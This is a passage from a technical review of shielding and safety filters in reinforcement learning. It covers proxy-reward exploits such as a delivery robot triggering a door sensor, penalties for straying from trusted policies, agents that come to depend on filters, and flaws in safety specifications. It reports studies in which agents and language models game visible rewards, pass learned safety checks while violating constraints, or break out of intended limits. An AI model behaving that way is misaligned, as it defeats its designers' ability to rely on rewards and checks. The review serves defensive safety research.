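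Other kinds of ability had similar effects. In the traffic simulation, when the researchers rounded accelerations to finer steps, the proxy reward stayed roughly constant but the true reward fell. In the pandemic simulation, the true reward tended to fall slightly when more testing gave the agent better information. In *Riverraid*, longer training on a proxy that penalised jerky movement too little first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

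Greater ability didn't always do harm. When the proxy rewarded the plane for surviving without shooting, larger models generally flew better and earned more points in the game, except for the agents that found the bug.

These results mean that testing a shield with a weak agent gives little evidence of how a stronger one will use the freedom the shield leaves. Checking that the proxy and true rewards usually rise together doesn't rule out exploitation either. The two were positively correlated in most of Pan and colleagues' tasks, including some where the agent exploited the proxy.

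Pan and colleagues also tried to detect exploitation by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. They scored each detector by how often it rated a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The three detectors they report in detail scored between 45 and 89 per cent across five tasks, and each fell below 60 per cent on at least one, so they aren't reliable enough to make up for what a shield misses.

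### Evidence from current systems

More recent systems still exploit their rewards. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned *AI Safety Gridworlds* into text tasks and found that language models, without any training on the tasks, scored well on the visible reward but badly on the hidden safety objective. Reinforcement learning on the visible reward widened the gap. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, collected 26 anecdotes of surprising AI behaviour, 16 of them newly documented by the researchers involved. They distinguish exploiting a flawed reward from breaking out of the limits developers intended, and report that both problems persist with modern foundation models. Because the anecdotes were selected, they can't show how common such behaviour is. Shields that rely on learned detectors face a related risk. *Safety Hacking in Constrained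 Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) uses the term *safety hacking* for outputs that pass a learned safety check but violate the real constraint.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* suggests combining safety constraints with a separate defence against wrong rewards. One such defence is to optimise the proxy but penalise the agent for moving too far from a trusted policy, such as typical human driving. *Correlated Proxies* gives this idea a mathematical basis. Under its definition, reward hacking occurs only when the proxy correlates with the true reward under the trusted policy and the agent earns less true reward than that policy does.

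Let $\mu_0(s,a)$ be the share of time that the trusted policy spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps discounted, and $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ the same for a new policy. The distance between them is

$$
\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu_0(s,a)} - 1 .
$$

Let $\tilde\Delta$ be the new policy's gain in average proxy reward and $\Delta^*$ its gain in average true reward, each measured in standard deviations under the trusted policy. If the correlation between the two rewards is $r$, and the new policy does nothing that the trusted one never does, then

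$$
\Delta^* \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(\tilde\Delta - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).
$$

If the expression in brackets is positive, the true reward must have improved. The method therefore maximises this expression instead of the proxy reward alone.

Suppose a trusted delivery robot enters the doorway on 10 per cent of its steps, 9 per cent with a parcel and 1 per cent without. The correlation between sensor firings and deliveries is then 0.94. With almost no discounting, the doorway exploit raises the proxy reward from 0.1 to 0.5 per step, a gain of 1.33 standard deviations. But the trusted robot seldom enters without a parcel, so $\chi^2$ is 26.5 and the square-root term is 1.71. This exceeds the gain, so the result is negative and the robot does better by keeping to the trusted policy.

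This works only if the recorded state shows whether the robot is carrying a parcel. If it doesn't, the exploit looks like a series of ordinary delivery steps. The distance falls to 4, the square root falls to 0.66, and the method counts the exploit as an improvement. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it requires the true reward to depend only on the recorded state and action. A shield that doesn't track parcels can't distinguish the exploit from ordinary deliveries either.

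The experiments used three of Pan and colleagues' environments and a tomato-watering gridworld. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs.

| Task | Trusted policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with $\chi^2$ penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
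| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Policies trained on the proxy alone did much worse than the trusted policy in every task, and the penalty prevented this. These figures use the best penalty weight found for each task, which is easier to pick when the true reward is known. Staying close to the trusted policy also limits improvement, most clearly in the pandemic task, where training on the true reward did far better.

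Penalising differences in individual actions was less effective. In the glucose task, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time differs little in any single action but can take the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Comparing how often the two policies visit each state reveals the difference.

The penalty discourages exploits that a shield has to allow, but it applies to averages, so it can't guarantee that no collision occurs. The shield can guarantee this if its model and specification are right.

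*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) presents a method meant to avoid the drawbacks of staying close. The method predicts how training would proceed with and without each new experience, and scores both outcomes with the reward model and value function learned so far. It reduced exploitation in four gridworlds and three simulated control tasks while performance on the intended objective kept improving.

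### Treating the reward as evidence

*Inverse reward design* uses the proxy as a clue to what the designers meant. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start from the assumption that designers choose a reward that works well in the environments they have in mind. If $\tilde w$ contains the weights in the proxy reward and $w^*$ the intended ones, the method assumes

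$$
P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\!\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[\,w^{*\top}\phi \mid \tilde w\,]\big).
$$

Here $\phi$ counts features of a run, such as steps on grass, and the expectation is the true value of what an agent with weights $\tilde w$ would do in the training environment. A larger $\beta$ means more confidence in the designer. The method then works backwards to estimate which intended rewards are plausible.

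In the experiments, a designer wrote a proxy reward for a robot on dirt and grass, and the test maps also contained 5 per cent lava. Since there was no lava in training, the robot cannot infer from the proxy what weight the designer intended for it. If −10, 0 and +5 are all plausible, the robot plans for −10 and goes around the lava. This method avoided lava much more reliably than following the proxy literally, although it did worse when it had to rely on a terrain classifier that had not been trained on lava.

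This could complement a shield whose specification leaves out a harm, provided the harm first appears in a new situation. It wouldn't help with the doorway. If the robot could already exploit the sensor in the training environment, the method would treat that exploit as what the designers wanted.

Planning for the worst case also makes the robot avoid good surprises, such as an unexpected pot of gold. In one version of the method, this protection against unlisted harms tends to make the robot stay where it is when it is very uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues hope to have the robot ask the designer instead. Their method also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, and it requires solving a planning problem many times.

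### Requiring progress

A shield can also enforce a liveness property such as "the robot keeps returning to the depot". Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, do this for policies that have already finished training. Their shield sets the probability of unsafe actions to zero and counts how often the agent passes up a chance to make progress. If the policy takes a progress action with probability $\mu(a)$, the shield raises its weight to

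$$
\mu(a) + \kappa\, n,
$$

where $n$ is the number of missed chances and $\kappa$ is an enforcement strength that people can adjust while the robot is running. The shield then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the robot outside the doorway heads for the depot with probability 0.01 and otherwise rolls back in. With $\kappa = 0.1$, ten missed chances raise the weight for going to the depot to 1.01, and rescaling makes the probability about one half. Another rule drops actions whose probability falls too low, so the robot can't delay the trip forever.

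This stops an agent from doing nothing useful forever, as long as the designers specify the right kind of progress, but it may barely affect an exploit. Anand and colleagues prove that if the requirement can still be met from every state, a suitable setting keeps the discounted reward as close as desired to that of the original policy. They present this as an advantage, which it is when the reward is right, but it also means that an exploit of a wrong reward can keep almost all its value. If the robot has to visit the depot only once every 100 steps, the doorway exploit loses less than 0.001 of its discounted return of 5.26.

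A deadline is more effective than "eventually". "Bring a new parcel within ten steps of the last one" leaves the robot no time for extra trips through the doorway. An ordinary safety shield can enforce this rule if its model includes parcels. But the deadline has to be realistic. If a person blocks the corridor for eleven steps, the robot can't meet the deadline without entering an occupied cell, so there might be no winning region for a shield that must guarantee both rules.

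## What does an agent learn when it is trained behind a shield?

The shield allows every move in the doorway exploit, so the agent sees what each one earns. When the shield blocks an action, the agent never finds out what that action would have earned. What it learns about blocked actions depends on how the training program scores a *request*, meaning the action the agent chose, whether or not the shield allowed it.

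### Scoring a request that the shield replaced

Suppose a person is standing in the cell north of the delivery robot. The robot requests "north" and the shield makes it wait. Waiting earns its ordinary reward, but the designer must also choose what the program records for "north". Alshiekh and colleagues discuss two options. With a *request penalty*, "north" gets a negative reward. With a *shared reward*, "north" gets the same reward as waiting.

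Let $Q(s,a)$ be the return the robot can expect if it requests $a$ in state $s$ and then acts as well as possible. Under a shared reward, requesting a blocked action has the same consequences as requesting its replacement $b(s)$, so

$$
Q(s,a) = Q(s,b(s)).
$$

If waiting is worth 1.2 and a detour 1.0, "north" is also worth 1.2, and the robot has no reason to prefer waiting to "north". If the detour were worth 1.3, the robot would take it and stop requesting "north", but because waiting is slow, not because "north" is dangerous. Alshiekh and colleagues accept this because their shield stays on after training.

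A request penalty $p$, subtracted from the ordinary reward, breaks the tie:

$$
Q(s,a) = Q(s,b(s)) - p.
$$

In principle any positive $p$ is enough, because a blocked request saves no time. The collision penalty in the aisle had to exceed 25 because crossing did save time. Still, someone has to choose $p$ by hand, and they can get it wrong. In Alshiekh and colleagues' version, the punishment replaces the ordinary reward. If the ordinary penalty is 1 per step and the punishment is only 0.5, the robot loses less by requesting "north" than by requesting "wait", so it does best by making unsafe requests. Penalties can also affect the route. In their larger grid world, an agent that submitted a ranking of three actions found the best path without request penalties but a worse one with them.

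Filters that replace a request with the closest safe action have a related problem. If the speed limit near people is 1 metre per second, the filter turns requests for 1.1 and 3 metres per second into the same movement with the same reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this *action aliasing*. The agent can't learn from the reward that 3 is much further over the limit than 1.1, so researchers often add another term to the training objective.

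### Snake without the shield

A pre-shield never offers "north", so the agent never requests it there. Its estimate for "north" comes from its initial settings and from similar situations. Since "north" is often a good move in an empty corridor, a neural network may rate it highly there too.

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* tested how agents trained behind a shield behave once it is removed. In a two-player version of Snake, an agent could win by collecting its apples first or by cutting off the other snake. The researchers trained agents for 270,000 steps, either with or without a shield. Some shields were *informed*, meaning they gave the agent a reward of −100 for every action they blocked, whether or not the agent would have chosen it. The table shows wins in 1,000 games after training for agents whose reward encouraged risky play.

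| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield that blocks risks above 1% | 698 | 906 |
| Informed shield that blocks risks above 1% | 776 | 919 |
| Informed shield that blocks risks above 50% | 741 | 925 |

All three agents trained with shields did worse without one than the agent that had never had a shield. They also collided more often in the unshielded test games run during training (1,000 games after every 10,000 steps). With a shield in place, all four agents won almost equally often, so tests run only with the shield would not have shown the difference between 698 and 870.

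The penalties helped less than one might expect. The paper suggests that the rule is harder to learn when the agent is penalised for an action that could cause a collision later, rather than for the action that directly causes one. The penalty may also have been too large. Losing reduces the reward by 100, so a 2 per cent risk of a fatal collision reduces the expected reward by 2, but the strict informed shield deducts the full 100 for taking that risk.

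The unshielded agent could learn from its collisions because the reward penalised losing. If the designers had left that penalty out, unshielded training would not have taught the agent to avoid collisions in this way.

### Withdrawing a shield gradually

In the Snake tests, the agents didn't learn from the games they played without a shield. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments in which agents continued training after the shield was removed, on six grid tasks where the agent can't see exactly which state it is in.

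A shield for such a task tracks the set $B$ of all states that fit the observations so far. It allows an action only if every set that could follow is winning. Suppose the delivery robot could be in cell 3 or cell 4 of a corridor, and a person is in cell 5. Moving east would be safe from cell 3 but not from cell 4, so the shield blocks it. If a scan shows that the robot is in cell 3, $B$ shrinks to one state and the shield allows the move. In one of the tasks, the agent used a scan when the shield had blocked two of its moves.

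In a maze with traps, extra information did not make up for the lack of a shield. An unshielded agent that received the observation, the set of possible states and the list of allowed actions did far worse than a shielded agent that received only the observation.

To test the effect of removing the shield, Carr and colleagues kept it on for 1,000 episodes, then either switched it off at once or applied it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. The violation counts are averages over the six tasks. Each training run lasted 5,000 episodes, and each episode had at most one violation.

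| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Withdrawn gradually | 27 | 5 |

After the sudden switch-off, nearly half of the remaining 4,000 episodes contained a violation. Gradual withdrawal led to far fewer violations, although its count during learning includes episodes in which the shield was still intervening. Even agents whose shield was switched off suddenly had fewer violations than agents that had never had one, the opposite of the Snake result. Besides the continued training, a likely reason is that rewards were rare in these tasks. In one of them, an unshielded agent acting at random reached the goal about 1 per cent of the time.

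Once the shield is gradually withdrawn, preventing violations depends on the reward. In two of the tasks, for example, the agent received −1,000 for being caught or hitting a trap and +1,000 for reaching the goal. If the reward didn't penalize the harm, an agent shielded only half the time would have regular chances to learn that a forbidden shortcut brings more reward.

### An ablation study with 880 agents

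In aerospace, engineers call a filter that monitors and overrides a controller *run time assurance*. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents to test whether they come to depend on such a filter. The study varied the type of filter, the learning algorithm and how replaced actions were scored, with ten random seeds per combination. After training, each agent did its task 100 times with the filter and 100 times without it.

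The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The spacecraft starts 100 to 150 metres from its target and has to come within 20 metres at less than 0.2 metres per second. The filter enforces speed limits, including one that falls as the spacecraft nears its target. The results below are for two-dimensional docking with one learning algorithm, PPO, and a filter that switches to a backup controller at the edge of a precomputed safe set.

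| Training | Interventions per episode with the filter | Violations per episode without it | Success with the filter | Success without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no safety penalty | 269 | 132 | 60% | 47% |
| No filter, penalty for violations | 1.0 | 1.1 | 67% | 68% |
| Filter, shared reward | 242 | 155 | 85% | 83% |
| Filter, request penalty | 1.1 | 1.2 | 88% | 89% |
| Filter, only the executed action recorded | 371 | 18 | 0% | 0% |

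During training, the agents without penalties had a reward that left out the speed limits, which makes the study a rare test of training behind a filter when the reward omits a harm. Without the filter, the shared-reward agents broke the limits about 155 times in an average episode of 230 steps. They still docked in 83 per cent of attempts, so a tester who looked only at success would have missed their dependence on the filter. A request penalty nearly eliminated the violations. The penalties were 0.001 for each intervention and at least 0.1 for each step above the maximum speed, which were small compared with the reward of 1 for docking.

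The last row of the table shows a third way to handle replaced actions, which is to record the filter's action in the training data instead of the one the agent requested. With PPO, agents trained this way never learned to dock. The filter intervened at practically every step, and without it their episodes lasted 18 steps on average.

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents "sometimes" become dependent on the filter. In two-dimensional docking, one filter simulated its backup controller instead of using a precomputed safe set. Removing this filter cut the shared-reward agents' success rate from 92 to 34 per cent. Agents with request penalties also became dependent, and their success rate fell from 73 to 46 per cent. In three-dimensional docking, agents with request penalties did equally well with and without the filter, and on the pendulum neither group became dependent. Results also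 varied between random seeds. The study didn't test how the size of the penalty affects dependence.

*Learning When to Act* (2026) removed both the filter that overrides an agent's actions and the penalty for triggering it, for agents that also decide how long to wait between control updates. The intervals became shorter by a factor of 1.27 to 1.84, but because the filter and penalty were removed together, the comparison can't show which of them mattered.

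### Teaching the policy what the filter does

Some recent methods train agents behind a filter but aim to do without it later. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) do this to save computing time. A joint filter for 20 robots takes 16.9 milliseconds per step, whereas their learned policy takes 0.6 milliseconds per robot. When they trained robots with a standard algorithm behind the filter and then removed the filter, 98 per cent of episodes ended in a collision. They attribute this to the algorithm overvaluing unsafe requests, because the filter had always corrected them, and to the training data containing hardly any near-collisions.

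Their method learns only from actions that the filter executed. It also generates artificial near-collision states, computes the filter's action in each one, and trains the policy to copy that action, so the robots never have to enter those states. With the filter removed, policies that used only nearby observations had no collisions in 1,800 episodes. In the hardest setting, policies that observed the whole scene collided in 7 to 8 per cent of episodes, and a competing method that adds safety terms to the reward collided in up to 67 per cent.

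Gadipudi and colleagues also prove that small copying errors don't add up. Let $h$ be a robot's distance from a safety margin, negative once it has crossed the margin. The filter requires $\dot h \ge -\alpha h$. If the learned policy breaks this condition by at most $\bar\nu$, then

$$
h \ge -\frac{\bar\nu}{\alpha}
$$

at all times, for robots that start outside the margin and whose speed follows commands directly. With $\bar\nu = 0.1$ metres per second and $\alpha = 2$ per second, a robot goes at most 5 centimetres past the margin. At that point the condition requires it to back away at 0.1 metres per second, and the error can cancel that movement but can't push the robot any further.

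This makes safety less dependent on the reward than a penalty does, because the policy copies only actions that the filter produced, and the filter doesn't use the reward. But the bound on the probability of a collision assumes that the artificial states cover the places the robots visit, and a wrong reward could lead the robots to places outside them. The experiments didn't test this, because their reward included a term for collisions.

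Other researchers intend to keep the filter in deployment, so the policy's dependence on it is not a defect. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* recommends training and deploying with the same filter, and *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) calls this critical to its approach. Its robots learn to avoid unnecessary overrides because they experience the consequences during training. *FAITH* (2026) adds no safety term to the task reward, so the agent receives the reward for whatever action the filter executes, regardless of what it requested. These designs avoid penalizing the policy for its requests, but they also give it no reason to avoid a dangerous request when the filter's replacement works well.

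### What a count of interventions can reveal

A wrong reward can cause many interventions if the robot first trained without a shield, learned that collisions earn reward, and keeps attempting them once it has a shield. A robot that has always trained behind a shield never receives the reward for a collision, so the number of interventions may not reveal the error.

Suppose two versions of the reward differ only for actions that an absolute shield blocks. One gives −100 for entering an occupied cell and the other gives +100. The learning algorithm never receives either number. With the same random seed, both versions produce the same training data, policy and number of interventions, however the program scores replaced actions. Nobody can therefore determine from the training records which version was used. A probabilistic shield hides less of the difference because it allows some violations.

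The count still contains some information, but mostly about the scoring rule:

- With a shared reward, it can be high even if the reward is perfect, because unsafe requests cost nothing. It shows how often the agent is near a limit and how it happens to break ties.
- With a request penalty, it should fall under any reward. A low count shows that the agent has learned where the shield intervenes. If the count stays high, the penalty may be badly designed, or the agent may be unable to observe what the shield responds to.
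- When the data contain only executed actions, the agent gets no direct feedback on its requests. In the docking task, the count of 371 was a sign of failed learning.

With a pre-shield, engineers cannot count how often the agent tries a blocked action, because the agent can choose only from the allowed list. They could log how many actions the shield removes, but that measures how dangerous the situation is. They could also log which action the agent would have picked from the full list, but the agent has never tried the blocked actions in that situation, so its estimates for them are weak evidence about the reward.

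The shield therefore hides reward errors that affect only blocked actions. These errors do no harm while the shield works, but they matter if the shield's model fails, if someone loosens the shield, or if another team reuses the reward on a robot without a shield. The mistake behind such an error may also affect allowed actions, as when a sensor counts every delivery ten times.

### An audit without the shield

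The docking results suggest that intervention counts are more useful for agents trained without a filter. Once the filter was turned on, these agents triggered 269 interventions per episode if their reward had omitted the speed limits, and 1.0 if it had penalized violations. Here the missing term showed up in the count because the agents had experienced speeding during training.

The following audit is derived from these results. No published source seems to propose it, although the Snake and docking studies both include unshielded tests.

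1. Train a copy of the agent in simulation, without the shield, on the same proxy reward. Running the shielded agent unshielded isn't enough, because it hasn't learned what forbidden actions earn.
2. Compute the shield's list of allowed actions at every step, but let all actions through. Record each forbidden one.
3. Return the simulator to each recorded state and compare the forbidden action with the best allowed one, over many runs.
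4. Split the difference into the separate terms of the reward.
5. Correct the faulty term, train again and repeat.

Step 3 estimates

$$
D(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \max_{a' \in \nabla(s)} Q(s,a'),
$$

with $Q$ now measured without the shield. If $D$ is positive, the reward prefers the forbidden action. If it is negative, the agent was probably exploring or hadn't finished learning. The reward is a sum of terms, so $D$ is too, and the terms show where the preference comes from. For the aisle, where crossing saves time worth 0.5 and causes a collision 2 per cent of the time, the results would be:

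| Reward | From time saved | From collisions | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collision penalty | +0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Penalty of 5 | +0.5 | −0.1 | +0.4 |
| Penalty of 30, each delivery counted ten times | +5.0 | −0.6 | +4.4 |
| Penalty of 30, sensor working | +0.5 | −0.6 | −0.1 |

A zero for collisions in a simulation that contains them means the designers left the harm out. A small negative number means the penalty is too weak. In the row with the faulty sensor, the penalty would normally be large enough, and the error is in the value of the time saved.

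The audit needs a simulator that represents the harm and its consequences, and the shield's own model may not be detailed enough for this. The audit can also miss errors in places the agent doesn't visit. With the original door sensor, the unshielded robot would stay in the doorway and might never request a forbidden move, so the audit could miss that its reward has no collision penalty. Testers should therefore also start runs from states near the shield's limits, much as Gadipudi and colleagues generate near-collisions.

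A positive $D$ doesn't always mean that the reward is wrong. The tank's shield forbids opening the valve at 94 litres even if an overflow would follow only once in 64 times, and opening it might be worth that risk under a sensible reward. Testers would have to check how often the forbidden action leads to harm before changing the reward.

The audit also covers only forbidden actions, so it can't replace tests run with the shield on. With the partly repaired door sensor, the audit would reveal the missing collision penalty but not the doorway exploit, which would appear only after a shield or a corrected penalty had stopped the collisions.

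## Can the safety specification be wrong in the same way as the reward?

People write the safety specification just as they write the reward, so the two can omit the same harms. Proofs about shields don't rule this out, because they take the specification as given. An audit that runs the agent without its shield uses the list of forbidden actions to find errors in the reward, so it can't find a harm that is missing from both the list and the reward.

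### The argument for a shared blind spot

A sceptic could argue as follows:

1. The proxy reward is wrong because its designers overlooked something or couldn't express it.
2. The same people, or colleagues who think about the task in the same way, write the safety specification.
3. They are therefore likely to make the same mistake again.
4. A shield blocks only actions that could violate its specification.
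5. The shield therefore tends to fail where the reward has already failed.

Step 4 is true by construction. Step 3 is weak when a penalty is too small but strong when nobody thought of the harm. Step 3 also applies to the door sensor, since designers who believed that every firing meant a delivery had no reason to write a rule about firings.

A shield still has some value when designers often forget the same harm in both the reward and the specification. Suppose that, out of 100 projects, 20 omit a certain harm from the reward and 20 omit it from the specification. If the two oversights are independent, the specification would cover the harm in 16 of the 20 projects with a faulty reward, on average. If half the teams that forget the harm in the reward also forget it in the specification, it would cover the harm in 10 of the 20. These figures are invented, and the overlap will differ from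 team to team.

Designers can also weaken the protection by relying on the shield to replace part of the reward. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that the reward can be simpler when the shield already enforces part of the objective. If the robot's designers drop their collision penalty for this reason, the reward no longer discourages collisions that a faulty collision rule fails to block.

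### Why a prohibition can be easier to get right

A reward has to rank every behaviour the agent might find, including those nobody has imagined, while a prohibition only has to divide them into allowed and forbidden. Ten outcomes can be ranked in about 3.6 million ways but divided into allowed and forbidden in only 1,024.

People can also check a prohibition separately from the task. A heating engineer could review the four conditions in the water tank's specification without knowing anything about the heater's energy consumption.

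Some harms need longer specifications than others. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for writing rules that constrain agents built on language models. Twelve rules written in it covered 250 hazardous household tasks, and one of them, about where a robot may pour liquids, handled 96. Company policies are longer. The benchmark in *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) has 1,080 rules for six web environments. People may find a specification of that length no easier to check than a reward.

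### Missing rules and impossible ones

A missing rule is hard to notice once the shield is running, because testers count violations of the rules they have. If no rule forbids breaking vases, a robot can break one on every trip and testers will count no violations.

A specification can also demand too much. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a pump in a mine. The pump must run when the water is high, to prevent flooding, and stay off when there is methane, to prevent an explosion:

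$$
\mathbf{G}(\text{highwater} \rightarrow \mathbf{X}\,\text{pump}), \qquad
\mathbf{G}(\text{methane} \rightarrow \mathbf{X}\,\neg\text{pump}).
$$

If high water and methane occur together, the pump has to be both on and off in the next step. The designers avoid this by assuming that the two never coincide. Without that assumption, no strategy can guarantee both rules. In the model, two steps of pumping bring the water down, but pumping early doesn't help, because methane can appear first and force the pump off while the water rises.

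When no safe action exists, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends lowering the safety requirements if possible. Someone then has to rank bad outcomes, such as a flood and an explosion, even though a prohibition was supposed to make ranking unnecessary.

Georgescu and colleagues automate the repair. If the sensors report methane and high water together, their system pauses the agent and weakens the assumption to fit what happened. A synthesis program then checks whether the rules are still achievable. If they aren't, it produces a *counter-strategy*, a plan by which the environment could force a violation. A learning program then uses the counter-strategy to weaken the rules.

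This is safer than lifting every restriction when the model fails, and engineers can read which rule changed. But the two formulas don't specify that an explosion is worse than a flood, so engineers still have to provide that judgement, or at least review the repair before the pump restarts.

Other rules are too strict even though a safe action remains. Alshiekh and colleagues list "always driving in the correct lane" among the requirements one might enforce on an autonomous car. Taken literally, this rule would require a car to wait forever behind a broken-down lorry if the only way past crossed into another lane.

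### Preferences written as safety rules

One rule that Alshiekh and colleagues enforced in *Seaquest* forbids the submarine from surfacing when it has plenty of oxygen and no divers on board. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) explains that the player loses a life by surfacing without divers, so the rule, which sounds like advice on how to play well, also prevents a loss.

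The 2023 paper's specification contains a clearer example of a preference. It allows the submarine to surface only if it is very low on oxygen, is low on oxygen and has a diver, or has six divers. Surfacing with one diver and plenty of oxygen earns the player points and a full oxygen supply, but the specification counts it as unsafe because it makes the game "unnecessarily harder".

Writing this preference as a safety rule prevents any trade-off, even when surfacing early would be the best move. It also makes the violation count harder to interpret, because a lost submarine and a questionable tactic each count as one violation.

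Designers may still want a shield to enforce a preference, such as the limit of one doorway entry per loaded parcel. The argument that prohibitions are easier to write doesn't apply to such rules.

### Goals that blocking alone can't secure

A shield that only blocks actions can at most keep a liveness property achievable, such as "the robot eventually fetches another parcel". For example, the shield could stop the robot from draining its battery so far that it can't reach the depot. Georgescu and colleagues describe a shield that blocks moves that would make a required goal unreachable, but they state that it doesn't force the agent to pursue the goal.

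*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that such blocking is enough under certain assumptions about the agent. One is that the agent is *ε-greedy*, meaning it usually takes the action it rates highest but picks a random one with a small probability ε. Given unlimited time, such an agent will try every allowed action.

This is little help against the doorway exploit. Suppose ε is 0.05 and the robot has five actions, so it picks any particular action by chance with probability 0.01. If the depot is four moves from the doorway and the robot always prefers to turn back, it needs four lucky moves in a row:

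$$
0.01^4 = 10^{-8}.
$$

If it made one attempt every two seconds, the robot would reach the depot about once every six years. It would satisfy the "eventually" requirement while earning almost the full reward from the exploit.

If a shield that forces progress steps in early, it may interrupt an agent that was about to make progress by itself. A realistic deadline avoids the uncertainty about when to step in.

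### Checking the specification before deployment

Designers can test some properties of a specification before they use it. One is whether the agent can satisfy it at all, which Alshiekh and colleagues call *realizability*. With the winning region $W$ and the initial state $s_0$, the test is

$$
s_0 \in W .
$$

The pump's specification fails this test as soon as the designers remove the assumption about methane and water, and the counter-strategy shows them why. But passing the test can be misleading, because an unrealistic assumption makes a specification easier to satisfy. If the designers assumed that the water was never high, the flooding rule would pass even if the pump never ran.

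A specification can pass for a worse reason, namely that it is trivially true. Take the rule "if the sensor reports a person ahead, don't move forward". If a wiring fault means that the sensor never reports anyone, the robot obeys the rule whatever it does. Designers can look for this by checking whether the shield ever removes an action from the full set $A$:

$$
\nabla(s) \neq A \quad\text{for some reachable winning state } s .
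$$

They should do this for each rule separately, because one working rule can hide another that never applies. They can also replace "don't move forward" with something impossible. If the specification is still satisfiable and blocks nothing new, the condition that a person is ahead never arises in the model. Contradictory assumptions cause the same problem for every rule at once, because a specification of the form "if the assumptions hold, then the rules hold" is true of every run in which the assumptions fail.

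To find rules that are too strict, designers can replay recordings of good behaviour and list the steps that the shield would have blocked. The recordings should come from people or a trusted controller, since an agent trained on the proxy reward may have learned the exploit that a rule should stop. In a related test, Wang and colleagues gave a household robot safe tasks with and without their rules. The rules lowered its success rate from 58.62 to 54.26 per cent, a loss of about one in thirteen of the tasks it could otherwise complete.

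None of these checks finds a missing rule. An empty specification, for example, is satisfiable and blocks no good behaviour. The check for triviality would expose it, but wouldn't show which harms to add. To identify those harms, designers need information from outside the project, such as accident reports or the concerns of people who use the corridors. They can replay recorded accidents to see whether the shield would have prevented them. Asking other people also weakens step 2 of the sceptic's argument, because the specification no longer depends only on those who wrote the reward.

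### Learning rules from catastrophes

Designers don't have to foresee a harm if the agent can learn from it afterwards. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, store every catastrophic combination of state and action in a table $\mathcal{T}$. The shield then allows

$$
\nabla(s) = \{\, a : (s,a) \notin \mathcal{T} \,\}.
$$

Each mistake has to happen once, but the agent never repeats it. Several agents can share the table, so the record of an accident involving one car could protect a whole fleet.

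The experiments used a small grid world where lava appears on different tiles in different episodes. In the single-agent experiment, the method was the only one tested that reached the best policy, while several of the others learned to barely move. Ten agents sharing one table reached the best policy about ten times faster than ten agents with separate tables. The results are averages over five runs in a deliberately simple world.

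How much such a table helps depends on how often the same mistake would recur. Suppose the delivery robot faces one common trap, with a 1 per cent chance of an accident per trip, and 1,000 rare ones, each with a chance of 1 in 100,000. In 1,000 trips, a robot without a table has 20 accidents on average, half of them from the common trap. With a perfect table, the expected number is

$$
\sum_i \big(1-(1-p_i)^{1000}\big) \approx 1 + 10 = 11 ,
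$$

where $p_i$ is the chance of accident $i$ on each trip. The table removes nearly all the repeats of the common accident but hardly any of the rare ones.

The method also requires someone to identify the action that caused the accident. If the water tank overflows, the mistake may have been opening the valve three seconds earlier rather than the last action before the overflow. Shperberg and colleagues assume that the agent receives a correct label for every action. They suggest that a simulator could find the cause by working backwards, or that experts could investigate, as they do after aircraft accidents.

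Learning a shield this way weakens the sceptic's argument, since people often recognise a harm that they failed to predict. But the source of the labels matters. Shperberg and colleagues mention strongly negative rewards as one way to notice an unsafe event. If the proxy reward omits collisions, this method would never record them, and the table would have the same gap as the reward. A separate accident report avoids this problem, provided people regard the event as an accident.

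A table of past mistakes works only if the agent returns to the same states. A neural network could generalise to similar situations, but Shperberg and colleagues warn that it could also block safe actions and let the agent repeat old mistakes.

### Rules for language-model agents

An AgentSpec rule specifies an event that triggers a check, the conditions to test, and a response. For example, before a bank transfer, a rule can check whether the recipient is a family member and ask the user for approval if not. Other responses are to stop the agent, run a predefined action, or have the language model reconsider. Unlike the tank's shield, AgentSpec doesn't solve a game to find states from which harm is unavoidable, so someone has to write rules that act early enough to prevent harm.

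Wang and colleagues tested handwritten rules and rules written by OpenAI's o1 model. The table shows how many risky cases each set caught.

| Agent | Rules written by hand | Rules written by o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | Over 90% | 87.26% |
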